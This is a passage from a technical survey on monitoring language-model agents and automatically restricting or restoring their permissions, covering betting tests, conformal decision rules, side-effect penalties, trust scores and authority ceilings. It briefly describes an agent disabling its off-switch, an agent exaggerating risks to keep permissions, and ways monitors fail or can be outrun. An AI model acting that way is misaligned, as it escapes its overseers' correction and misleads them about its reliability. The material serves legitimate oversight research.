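Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to language-model agents in *E-valuator*. Another program scores each step of a run, and the test uses those scores to estimate whether the run will fail. They had to learn from past runs what scores to expect in successes and failures. Their method needs at least 59 successful runs to set an alarm level that keeps false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. The self-restriction rule is simpler to apply because the agent's own forecast already gives the probability of a miss if the agent is right. An alarm level set from past runs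 can still catch more failures than the strict 1/α level, but the limit on false alarms then holds only with high probability (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026).

### What rate to test against

Because the rival rate is set at 10%, the alarm may take a very long time to go off if the agent's true miss rate is 5%, even though that is two and a half times its forecast. At 5%, the misses and the clean edits almost exactly offset each other, so the total doesn't grow steadily.

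The monitor can guard against this by placing several bets and averaging the results. For five misses in fifty edits, the ratio is about 24 against a rival rate of 5%, 68 against 10% and 11 against 20%. The average is 34, still above the alarm level of 20. The same level applies to the average because, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes, a weighted average of e-values is also an e-value.

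### One record or several

A single record for all of an agent's actions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the office agent forecasts a 2% chance of a miss for each action, then writes 450 drafts with no misses and makes 50 edits with five misses. Overall it has five misses where ten were expected, so it looks better than it claimed, although its edits go wrong five times as often as forecast. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) warns of a similar problem, in which forecast errors under different conditions cancel out in the combined record.

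Separate records for each permission class avoid this, but they increase the number of tests. With five classes and a 5% limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 25%. To keep the overall limit at 5%, the monitor could allow 1% per class, which raises the alarm level to 100. It would then take six misses in fifty edits to trigger the alarm, and five would no longer be enough.

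Separate records still seem better, because the monitor removes permissions one class at a time and needs to know which class is the problem.

### How much history to keep

A long record of good forecasts can protect an agent that has begun to fail, perhaps because its surroundings have changed. After 200 clean edits, the total in the running example has fallen to about 0.00000004, so it would take thirteen misses in a row to reach 20.

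Farran reduces this problem by starting a new test at every observation and taking a weighted average of the tests. The test that starts at observation n has a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), so the weights add up to 1 and the false-alarm limit still holds. For the office agent, this would reduce the thirteen misses to seven, which is still a lot.

A simpler method is to reset the total to 1 after every fifty edits. Each block of fifty then has its own 5% limit, so a well-calibrated agent could face a false alarm as often as once in a thousand edits. That rate is probably acceptable for edits, because a person can make them until the agent gets its permission back.

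The guarantee also makes detection slower. In Farran's simulations of a sudden change, the new method took 77 observations on average to detect it, while an older detector called ADWIN took 27. ADWIN also raised fewer false alarms (0.9% against 3.8%), but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over an indefinite period, and its low rate might not hold on longer or different data.

### Serious misses and pessimistic forecasts

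An undeclared email to a customer is worse than an undeclared change of font, but counting it more than once would break the test. If every miss counted double, each would multiply the total by 25 instead of 5. The average multiplier for a well-calibrated agent would then be 0.02 × 25 + 0.90 = 1.4, so its total would grow on average even though its forecasts were right.

Asking for a separate forecast of serious side effects avoids the problem. Suppose the agent gives each edit a 0.1% chance of sending an undeclared message outside the firm, and the monitor tests this against a rival rate of 5%. One such message multiplies the total by 50, which is enough for an alarm if it comes within the first 19 edits. For actions that nobody can undo, even one wrong forecast may be too many. Wei and Xiong want a person to give fresh approval before an agent gets authority for irreversible effects, which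 protects the owner from the start.

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. If the agent gives each of fifty edits a 20% chance of a miss and only one misses, its forecasts are clearly too high, since a well-calibrated agent would see at most one miss about 0.02% of the time. The test above doesn't detect this because it bets only on too many misses. There is little reason to remove the permission when the edits are safer than the agent believes. But the exaggerated forecasts could cause a gate to block safe edits, so the monitor should run a second test in the other direction and use the result to correct them. Ignoring pessimism would also make it easy for an agent to protect its permissions by exaggerating every risk.

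Farran's calibration monitor reacts to any change in calibration, including an improvement, so someone has to check the direction of the change before restricting the agent. It also raises no alarm about an agent that has been overconfident from the start, because that agent's calibration hasn't changed. It could therefore supplement the likelihood ratio but not replace it.

### Alarm levels from successful runs

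*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, an alarm that warns when a robot is about to fail its task. FIPER needs no stated probabilities and no examples of failure. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a level that a new case of the same kind will exceed with at most a chosen probability.

FIPER calculates two scores as the robot works. One measures how much the robot's observations differ from those in successful runs. The other measures how widely the many possible next movements it generates vary. FIPER sums each score over a short recent period and compares the sums with thresholds set from 50 successful runs for each simulated task, or 10 for each real one.

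The researchers tested several versions on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope. One used a constant level for the whole run. Another used a band that follows the usual rise and fall of the scores and is wide enough to contain most successful runs from start to finish. A third set a separate level for each moment.

| Alarm requires | Alarm level | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
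|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores too high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores too high | Band | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores too high | Moment by moment | 91% | 35% |
| Either score too high | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score too high | Band | 98% | 82% |
| Either score too high | Moment by moment | 100% | 95% |

When an alarm requires both scores to be too high, the constant level and the band guarantee a limit on false alarms, which the researchers varied between 1% and 10%. The measured false alarm rates are higher, presumably in part because the tests included altered objects and positions, while the guarantee covers only familiar conditions. The moment-by-moment level has no guaranteed limit, but Römer and colleagues preferred it for FIPER because it gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning. Limiting false alarms also doesn't guarantee how many failures the system will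 catch.

The results support keeping a limited recent history. An alarm based on a single moment flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up the scores from the start of the run gave late warnings, mainly because failed runs last longer and so reach higher totals.

FIPER judges one run at a time and does not remove permissions, but a monitor could set its alarm level in a similar way for an agent that declares changes without giving probabilities. The monitor would base that level on the largest number of misses in any fifty consecutive edits, using periods of work that people had checked and found acceptable. It could also combine the misses with another warning sign, such as an unfamiliar type of sheet. Römer and colleagues suggest that an alarm on either score alone may be better where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. By the same reasoning, either sign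 might be enough to suspend deletions, while edits could continue until both appeared.

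## Can caution be adjusted automatically with a guaranteed limit on harm?

The tests described so far raise an alarm, but someone still has to decide what to change in response. Another approach adjusts the agent's caution slightly after every action, raising it when something goes wrong and lowering it when nothing does. A short proof shows that this keeps average harm close to a limit the owner chooses, provided the agent always has a safe option. The published versions limit harm rather than errors in forecasts, so they need some changes to fit the self-restriction rule.

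### The update rule

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) starts with a family of decision rules, one for each value of a conservatism parameter λ. In this section, a higher λ means more caution. The paper mostly uses the opposite convention, so the formulas below reverse the sign of λ.

After each step, the monitor records a loss between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm. The owner chooses a target α for the average loss and a step size η, which controls how fast the caution changes. The monitor then updates λ:

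λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (loss − α)

A loss above the target raises λ, and a loss below it lowers λ. The update doesn't need a model of the world or any probabilities.

The guarantee depends on a condition called eventual safety. This requires a level of caution, λ_safe, high enough that whenever λ stays at or above it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever else happens. The K steps allow for slow reactions, since a moving robot may need a moment to get out of someone's way. An office agent that writes drafts instead of editing records can stop causing harm at once, so its K could be 1.

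If the condition holds, and λ does not start more than η above λ_safe, the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ(0)) / η + K] / T

The second term shrinks as T grows, so in the long run the average loss is at most α.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Each update adds η × (loss − α) to λ, so after T steps λ has changed by η times the total loss in excess of αT. Rearranging gives

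average loss = α + (λ(T) − λ(0)) / (ηT)

The average loss can therefore stay well above α only if λ keeps rising, and eventual safety prevents that. Each step raises λ by at most η. Once λ has been at or above λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α, so λ is no higher than it was K steps earlier. Therefore λ never exceeds λ_safe + Kη, and substituting this for λ(T) gives the bound. The argument doesn't depend on chance, so the bound holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary chose.

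Lekeufack and colleagues tested the update on a video of pedestrians on a university campus. A simulated robot had to cross the same space, and λ determined how strongly its planner avoided people. With a large enough step size, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A robot that ignored people took less than 9 seconds but hit someone, and a robot with fixed high caution never arrived. With the smallest step size, λ rose too slowly and the robot collided.

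The most relevant comparison for the self-restriction rule is with a rival method that reacted to wrong forecasts. Whenever it mispredicted a pedestrian's path, it widened the area around people that the robot had to avoid. The robot took 25 to 27 seconds and still had collisions. At one point, the areas grew so large that the robot could not move, even though the mispredicted pedestrian was far away and not in the robot's path. This is only one video, but the robot got stuck much as the planner CMAX did.

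### A penalty for side effects

To use λ for side effects, the monitor needs a measure of how much each action changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed one called Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP). It compares an action with doing nothing and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

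Here s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect if it took that action and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. The agent chooses its actions to maximise

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where the scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the extra goals don't matter.

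Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, so the designer doesn't have to list vases as things to protect. The extra goals don't have to resemble what the owner wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in their small grid worlds. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with this penalty avoided the side effect in all five test worlds. In one, it had to reach its destination without pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

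The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases. Otherwise an agent about to be shut down could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

A simpler version of AUP that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch anyway. Suppose one of the extra goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each later step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though disabling the switch is worth 250 more than being shut down. A one-step comparison can similarly miss a side effect that takes several steps to appear.

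*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later applied AUP to much larger game worlds, where it reduced side effects while still earning competitive rewards. The paper also notes that some environments have no "do nothing" action.

In AUP, the designer sets λ once and has no formula for choosing it. Values that were too small brought back side effects in one grid world, while any value above 1 stopped the agent from ever reaching its goal.

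### Tuning the penalty

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine this kind of penalty with the automatic update. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several overseers score each action the agent is considering. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that produces a number. One of the available actions is a cautious baseline, a₀. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and the baseline's:

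Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λΔ(a)

where U is the agent's own score for the action, and the baseline wins ties. The monitor then observes the loss and updates λ.

An action can't beat the baseline once λ reaches (U(a) − U(a₀)) / Δ(a), its advantage divided by its penalty. Let λ̄ be the largest such ratio over all situations and actions, or zero if none is positive. When λ is at least λ̄, the agent always takes the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never causes a loss, so eventual safety holds with λ_safe = λ̄ and K = 1. Their main theorem follows:

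average loss over T steps ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ(0)) / η + 1] / T

The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a penalty above zero for every action except the baseline. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no amount of caution will block it. If the overseers give the two nearly the same score, λ has to rise very high to block the action, and the agent may cause a lot of harm before then.

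The assumption about the baseline may also fail, since even saving a draft could notify the wrong person. If the baseline causes harm more often than the target allows, raising λ won't bring the rate down to the target.

### A worked example

Suppose the office agent can edit the order sheet directly or write a draft for a person to approve. It scores the edit 0.9 and the draft 0.5, an advantage of 0.4 for the edit. The edit has a penalty of 2, based on the overseers' scores. Each miss counts as a loss of 1, and everything else counts as 0. The target is α = 0.05, the step size is η = 0.1, and λ starts at 0.

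- A miss adds 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to λ.
- A clean step subtracts 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

So 19 clean steps undo one miss. (The betting test described earlier also needed about 19, but that's a coincidence.)

The rule blocks the edit once λ reaches 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. Three misses in a row raise λ to 0.095, 0.19 and then 0.285, so the agent has to write drafts instead. After 18 clean drafts, λ is down to 0.195 and the agent can edit again. If that edit also misses, λ rises to 0.29 and 19 drafts follow. An agent whose edits always miss would repeat this cycle indefinitely, making one bad edit every 20 steps, which is exactly the 5% target.

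The 5% limit applies to all steps, including the harmless drafts, so the agent in the example could get every edit wrong and still stay within it. An owner who wants at most 5% of edits to go wrong would have to count only edits. But then an agent that isn't allowed to edit couldn't lower λ, so it would never regain the permission unless the monitor also counted forecasts about edits that a person makes.

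The limit is also loose at first. If λ̄ = 1, the bound after 100 steps is

0.05 + (1 / 0.1 + 1) / 100 = 0.16

Results close to this can occur. Suppose another action always causes a miss, and the rule doesn't block it until λ reaches 1. The agent takes it 11 times in a row before λ passes that level, then, after a short pause, once every 20 steps. That makes 15 misses in the first 100 steps. Overman and Bayati prove that, in general, the start-up term can't be improved by more than a constant factor. After 1,000 steps, the bound falls to 0.061.

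Starting cautiously, with λ at 1, tightens the bound after 100 steps to 0.06, but the agent then has to complete 161 clean steps before its first direct edit. A larger step size also tightens the bound, to 0.07 after 100 steps with η = 1 and λ starting at zero, but a single unlucky miss then stops all edits for the next 16 steps.

As with the betting test, a long clean record would delay restrictions on a failing agent if λ had no lower limit. After 1,000 clean steps from zero, λ would be −5, and the agent would need 55 misses in a row before it lost the ability to edit. A negative λ would also reward actions for differing from the baseline. In their software experiment, Overman and Bayati don't let λ fall below zero, which solves both problems. The guarantee still holds because the lower limit can only make the agent more cautious.

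### When the monitor is late or mistaken

The theorem assumes that the monitor sees each loss correctly and at once. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions for less convenient cases.

If each loss arrives at most D steps late, the bound becomes

α + [(λ̄ − λ(0)) / η + D + 1] / T

In the worked example, a delay of up to 20 steps raises the bound after 100 steps from 0.16 to 0.36, because the agent can repeat a mistake many times before the monitor reacts. The delay matters much less after 1,000 steps, when the bound including it is 0.081.

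If the monitor's readings are noisy but right on average, the bound gains the term

σ × √(2 ln(1/δ) / T)

where σ measures the size of the noise and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this adds only about 0.008 after 1,000 steps.

Errors in one direction are more serious because they don't average out. A monitor that overlooks half of all misses would keep the rate it observes near 5%, while the true rate could be 10%.

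### Results in games and software

Overman and Bayati tested their method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent wasn't penalised for violations it couldn't avoid. Overman and Bayati ran each setting 10 times, with 100 steps per run, η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero.

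| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets, though they slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games, probably because 100 steps were too few for the start-up term to fade. Stricter targets led to more caution, as they should. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the average peak λ rose from 0.49 with the 15% target to 0.82 with the 5% target.

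Caution reduced reward more in some games than in others. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target cut violations by about two fifths without any clear loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, even that target reduced reward by about a fifth.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations in the experiment, and the same labels determined both the baseline and the loss, so the baseline had zero loss by construction. The experiment was easier than office work in this respect, because an office agent has no such list of an action's side effects before it acts.

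Caution reduced performance more on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, where a violation meant choosing an unsafe patch. With no limit, the system solved 29.0% of the problems and had a violation rate of 55.0%. When it always chose the most cautious patch, it solved 12.0% and had no violations. With a 5% target, it solved 14.3% and had a violation rate of 5.0%. With a 20% target, it solved 17.7% and had a violation rate of 17.0%. The method kept violations close to or below the target, but at 5% it solved only slightly more problems than always choosing the most cautious patch did.

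Another test compared the automatic update with a fixed λ in a grid world where the danger changed with the seasons. The automatic version earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62, at nearly equal violation rates (22.9% and 22.5%). In single runs of 70 steps, the automatic version caused less harm than the fixed one in the dangerous season (61 against 88) but more in the safe season (55 against 19). The update relaxes caution when harm is below the target, even if the agent could have avoided the extra harm. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that a limit on average harm is poor protection against very rare catastrophes.

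### Setting the limit before the agent acts

These methods need some harm to occur before they become more cautious. An alternative is to choose the level of caution from past data. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, do this for agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each tap or swipe, and the system carries out only actions that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, they use n past actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. They pick the highest threshold for which

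(number of harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled actions and a 5% limit, the threshold may let through at most four harmful ones. If new actions are of the same kind as the labelled ones, then on average no more than 5% of all proposed actions will be both harmful and let through. If the system carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 10% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

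The requirement for similar data is hard to meet. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the later steps of a task may differ from the steps that supplied the calibration data, and that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee it over a whole task. Feng and colleagues give more weight to past data from the apps the agent now uses most, but this can correct only for differences they know about.

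*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the change an agent causes when it starts to behave differently. The method combines a safe policy, whose average harm is already acceptable, with a new policy that should perform better but might be dangerous. It limits how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the safe policy does. For each action, the combined policy takes the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

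Suppose the safe policy edits directly 5% of the time and writes drafts 95% of the time, while the new policy edits 60% of the time and writes drafts 40% of the time. With β = 2, the weight for edits is the smaller of 0.60 and 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, and the weight for drafts is the smaller of 0.40 and 2 × 0.95 = 1.90. Rescaling the resulting weights, 0.10 and 0.40, to sum to 1 gives 20% edits and 80% drafts. A very low β gives the safe policy, and a high β gives the new policy.

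To choose β, the method reweights the record of past actions to estimate how much harm each combined policy would cause. If a combined policy edits four times as often as the safe one, each past edit counts four times as much. The search begins with the most cautious value and stops before the estimated harm, plus a safety margin, exceeds α. The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

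where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change if someone replaced one data point. With B = 1, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0595. Strictly, the guarantee requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

One test of the method had a small language model propose sequences that imitate the structure of biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the task's constraints. A moderate limit kept that share down and slightly improved the best results, probably because fewer proposals were wasted.

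This approach suits an agent that has a reliable record and is about to receive a new model or new instructions. The safe policy must already make some edits, though, because a record of only drafts gives no information about edits. The guarantee also assumes the requests stay similar. Calibrated Collective Oversight doesn't rely on that assumption, but its agent has to cause some harm before λ rises. An owner could choose a starting policy with the first method and correct it later with the second.

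### Forecast misses as the loss

All of these methods respond to harm, or an estimate of it, and do not use the agent's forecast. If an edit does damage, λ rises by the same amount whether the agent had put the risk at 2% or 50%. If an edit does no damage, the step counts as harmless even when the forecast was wrong.

But the update also works with other kinds of loss. *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing* (Talli, Popovski and Simeone, 2026) uses a similar method to limit how often an agent fails to check the state of a robot or device when checking would have helped. There are at least three ways to define the loss for the self-restriction rule.

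The simplest choice, used in the worked example, counts each miss as 1. The share of steps with a miss is then at most α plus the start-up term, provided the fallback never causes misses. This bound doesn't limit harm that the agent declares in advance. If the agent says that an edit will delete a customer's records, and it does, the deletion doesn't count as a miss.

Another option is to use the Brier score, whose average would have a guaranteed limit if the fallback's forecasts score well enough. But this would penalize agents for working in unpredictable surroundings. The well-calibrated agent from the earlier example, which always forecasts 20%, would average 0.16, above a target of 0.05. It could meet that target only by avoiding actions with a risk above about 5%, however accurate its forecasts were.

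The third option matches the purpose of the rule most closely. The loss is the outcome (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) minus the agent's stated probability of a miss. This can be negative, but the proof still works, because a fallback without misses never has a loss above zero and one step still raises λ by at most η. The miss rate is then guaranteed to exceed the average forecast by at most α plus the start-up term. A miss raises λ more when the agent had forecast a lower probability. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a miss adds 0.093 to λ after a 2% forecast and 0.045 after a 50% forecast. As in any combined record, forecasts that are too high can still cancel out forecasts that are too low. Nobody seems to have tested this version on an agent.

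The closest experiment is in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024), which uses prediction errors as the loss for a robot among pedestrians. The robot predicts where people will walk and uses this to calculate how it can move safely. After seeing where they actually walked, it measures how much too loose or too strict its safety rule was and adjusts the rule. The guarantee limits how far off the rule is on average, but Huriot and Sibai state that it does not rule out collisions.

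In one test scene, the average loss was within 0.014 of each target. The two strictest targets led to no collisions. With the loosest, the robot was touching someone in 18 video frames, compared with 14 when it made no adjustments. A robot with perfect predictions and no adjustments still had 13 such frames, because it couldn't follow its planned speed exactly. Limiting forecast errors would therefore not have been enough to prevent harm in that scene.

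An owner who wants to limit both harm and forecast errors could have the monitor keep a separate value of λ for each and always apply the higher. Both guarantees would then hold, because either value alone can restrict the agent to writing drafts, which by assumption cause neither harm nor forecast errors. The agent would probably get less done than with one value. The monitor would still have to translate a continuous λ into permissions that an agent either has or lacks.

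## How should permissions be removed and given back?

Most published systems move an agent between a few levels of authority instead of adjusting a continuous number such as λ. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels: the agent may observe only, propose actions, act once a person approves, act alone within limits, or also delegate authority to other agents.

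The middle level lets the office agent edit with approval instead of losing edit access entirely. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides trust in the agent by the risk of the action to decide whether the agent should act, ask or refuse. With this rule, the same loss of trust could leave the agent's permission to draft unchanged, require approval for edits and block deletions.

A simple method of removing permissions is already in wide use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a programming agent that normally works without asking for approval, while a separate classifier blocks dangerous commands. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. This rule counts blocked actions, but a monitor could count wrong forecasts and restrict an agent in the same way.

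### One trust score for everything

In AGENTCAP, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao that cuts authority after anomalies, the trust score t runs from 0 to 1. By default it starts at 0.8 and changes after every outcome:

- an anomaly multiplies t by 0.7;
- a normal outcome closes 1% of the distance to 1, so t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t).

Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274, so the agent loses write access after the second and enters the sandbox after the third.

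Recovery is much slower. It takes 33 normal outcomes to get from 0.392 back to 0.560, and 79 to get from 0.560 back to 0.8. In an example policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single anomaly at the start would stop it from sending money until it had 79 normal outcomes.

These settings would penalize an agent even if its forecasts were accurate. Suppose the software labels every miss an anomaly, and the office agent has misses in 2% of its actions, exactly as it forecast. Its score would average 0.62 in the long run and would be below 0.8 most of the time. This is because the score depends only on how often things go wrong, whether or not the agent expected them to. The betting test described earlier would be a better trigger for the self-restriction rule.

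An agent can regain write access without anyone's approval, because AGENTCAP checks the agent's score at each request for authority and the score rises with each normal outcome. A sandboxed agent cannot recover this way. It gets no authority to use any tool, so it produces no normal outcomes, and each refused request counts as another anomaly. One more request would lower the score from 0.274 to 0.192. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no way for an agent to leave the sandbox, so presumably a person has to intervene. They tried 23 combinations of settings and found that agents entered the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies, but they did not test recovery.

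### Restricting quickly and restoring slowly

TRAP, the policy that Shihab and colleagues study, calculates its readiness score as follows:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each of the three inputs lies between 0 and 1. Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels, from 0 to 5. At every step, TRAP applies one of three rules:

- If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous step, the agent drops at once to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already lower.
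- If the score has been at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three steps in a row, the agent moves up one level.
- Otherwise the level stays the same.

Suppose an agent with trust of 0.7, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 scores 0.55 and holds level 3. If trust then falls to 0.5, stability falls to 0.7 and risk rises to 0.7, the score drops to 0.32 and the agent goes straight to level 1. To get back to level 2, it needs a score of at least 0.40 for three steps, and then at least 0.55 for three more steps to reach level 3. Regaining a level takes a higher score than keeping it, which stops the level from flickering when the score is close to a boundary. As a result, two agents that both score 0.52 can hold different levels if one is on its way down and the other is on its way up.

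Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that waits for three observations before changing permissions in either direction. They ran both on the same 100 simulated traces, in which conditions suddenly got worse at step 40 and began to improve at step 60. TRAP restricted the agent in the same step that conditions got worse, and the symmetric rule did so two steps later. TRAP made its first promotion an average of 10.7 steps after conditions began to improve, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

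This is weaker support for TRAP than it seems. The two-step delay follows directly from waiting for a third observation. The recovery time also ends at the first promotion, which may be well before the agent regains its old level. In addition, the two rules don't cut authority by the same amount. In the example above, the symmetric rule would stop at level 2, because going lower requires a score below 0.30. Its next promotion needs a score of 0.55, while TRAP's needs only 0.40 but just returns the agent to level 2. This probably explains part of the difference in recovery time. TRAP was faster in 34 of the 99 traces where both rules made a promotion, and equally fast in the other 65.

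TRAP can also restore authority too early. On average, 55.5% of its promotions during the recovery came while the trust input was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule. A fall in risk can raise the combined score before trust has recovered, so the monitor for the office agent should require the forecasting record itself to improve before restoring permissions. Requiring more evidence can add little delay. When Shihab and colleagues required four good observations instead of two, the first promotion came after 11.7 steps instead of 9.5. All these results concern sudden deterioration, and TRAP can fail to detect slow deterioration.

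It still makes sense for permissions to be easier to remove than to give back, because an owner can reverse an unnecessary restriction but may not be able to reverse the harm from an undeserved permission. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, makes restriction automatic and requires a person to confirm any expansion. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) does the same for each skill of an office assistant. Neither team has tested how well its rules for restricting and expanding permissions work.

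### Why success in one class should not restore another

Another weakness of AGENTCAP's single score is that safe reads can offset bad edits. After two bad edits, an agent can still read files, and 33 uneventful reads would undo the effect of one of those edits. But reading files safely gives almost no evidence that the agent now knows which sheets send emails.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, prevent this kind of compensation with five separate scores, which they call layers. The most basic one, the epistemic layer, measures whether the agent's claims are reliable. The others cover its behaviour, its role, its accountability to other agents and its compliance with institutional rules. A failed check counts three times as much as a passed one, and old checks gradually fade. A layer that passes a share ρ of its checks therefore settles at

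ρ / (ρ + 3 × (1 − ρ))

which is 0.75 for an agent that passes 90% of them. A low score in one layer also reduces the scores of the layers that depend on it.

An agent receives a capability, such as using a certain tool, only if its combined score is high enough and each layer required for that capability passes its own threshold. The system repeats this check at every step. Calibration tests can supply the evidence for the epistemic layer, so the design closely resembles the self-restriction rule. An agent that cooperates well but becomes confidently wrong should lose its risky capabilities.

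Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent whose pass rate on epistemic checks suddenly fell from about 90% to 30%, while its behaviour still passed 93% of the time. The agent lost a high-risk capability after 3.1 steps on average. That is surprisingly fast, because three steps with these settings lower the epistemic score only from about 0.75 to 0.70. The combined score was probably already close to its threshold. If so, a reliable agent could also lose the capability after a few unlucky checks. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often that would happen.

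A simpler solution for the office agent would be to keep a separate record for each permission class, as proposed earlier. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) similarly describes a telecom network agent that, if it fails too often on one category of incident, drops to a lower level for that category alone. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) goes further and lets trust vary with the side effect an agent requests, with a list of evidence and an expiry date for each decision.

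Separate records are shorter, so a monitor has to allow for luck. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this with the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate. If an agent was right in a share p of n cases, the bound is

[p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

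An agent that was right 45 times out of 50 scores 0.79, and one that was right 450 times out of 500 scores 0.87, although both were right 90% of the time. For a perfect record, the formula reduces to n / (n + 3.84), where n is the number of edits, so an agent must be right on 73 edits in a row to reach 0.95.

Jlassi and colleagues built their system to settle contradictions in a memory that several agents share, but two of its rules would also work well for controlling permissions. An agent's trust score can change only through outcomes that someone else has judged, and an agent that enters a new domain starts at a neutral 0.5, regardless of its record elsewhere.

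When an agent wrongly forecasts the side effects of one class of action, it may be sensible to suspend its permissions for riskier classes too. An agent that can't predict what an edit to a sheet will trigger probably can't predict what a deletion will trigger either. The monitor could therefore suspend deletions after wrong forecasts about edits, while accurate forecasts about edits would restore only editing.

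### A limit that no record can raise

Some permissions are too dangerous for an agent to earn through good forecasts. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that every grant of authority set a ceiling, the full set of effects the agent may ever cause under that grant. The system can reduce the agent's active authority at any time, but can expand it only on specified evidence and never beyond the ceiling. Only the user can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant. If the office agent's ceiling excludes deletions, for example, it can't earn permission to delete files no matter how accurate its forecasts are.

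Zhang and Zhang prove that every effect stays below the ceiling if an external monitor checks every action and never underestimates what an action can do. This holds even if all the evidence about the agent's reliability is false. They also show that if an agent can produce everything it needs for a promotion by itself, the owner has to assume that it can reach the ceiling. To keep a dangerous right out of reach for longer, the owner must make the promotion depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as an independent test or a person's approval.

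Each grant also lists the changes after which it remains valid. If someone replaces the agent's model and the list does not include that change, the system suspends the grant, even if the new model makes only ordinary requests. This suits the self-restriction rule because a forecasting record describes the agent as it was when it made the forecasts. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often such suspensions would interrupt useful work.

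Claude Code has similar fixed limits. According to *permission modes* in Anthropic's documentation for the product, a user can write deny rules that block an action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

### The recovery problem

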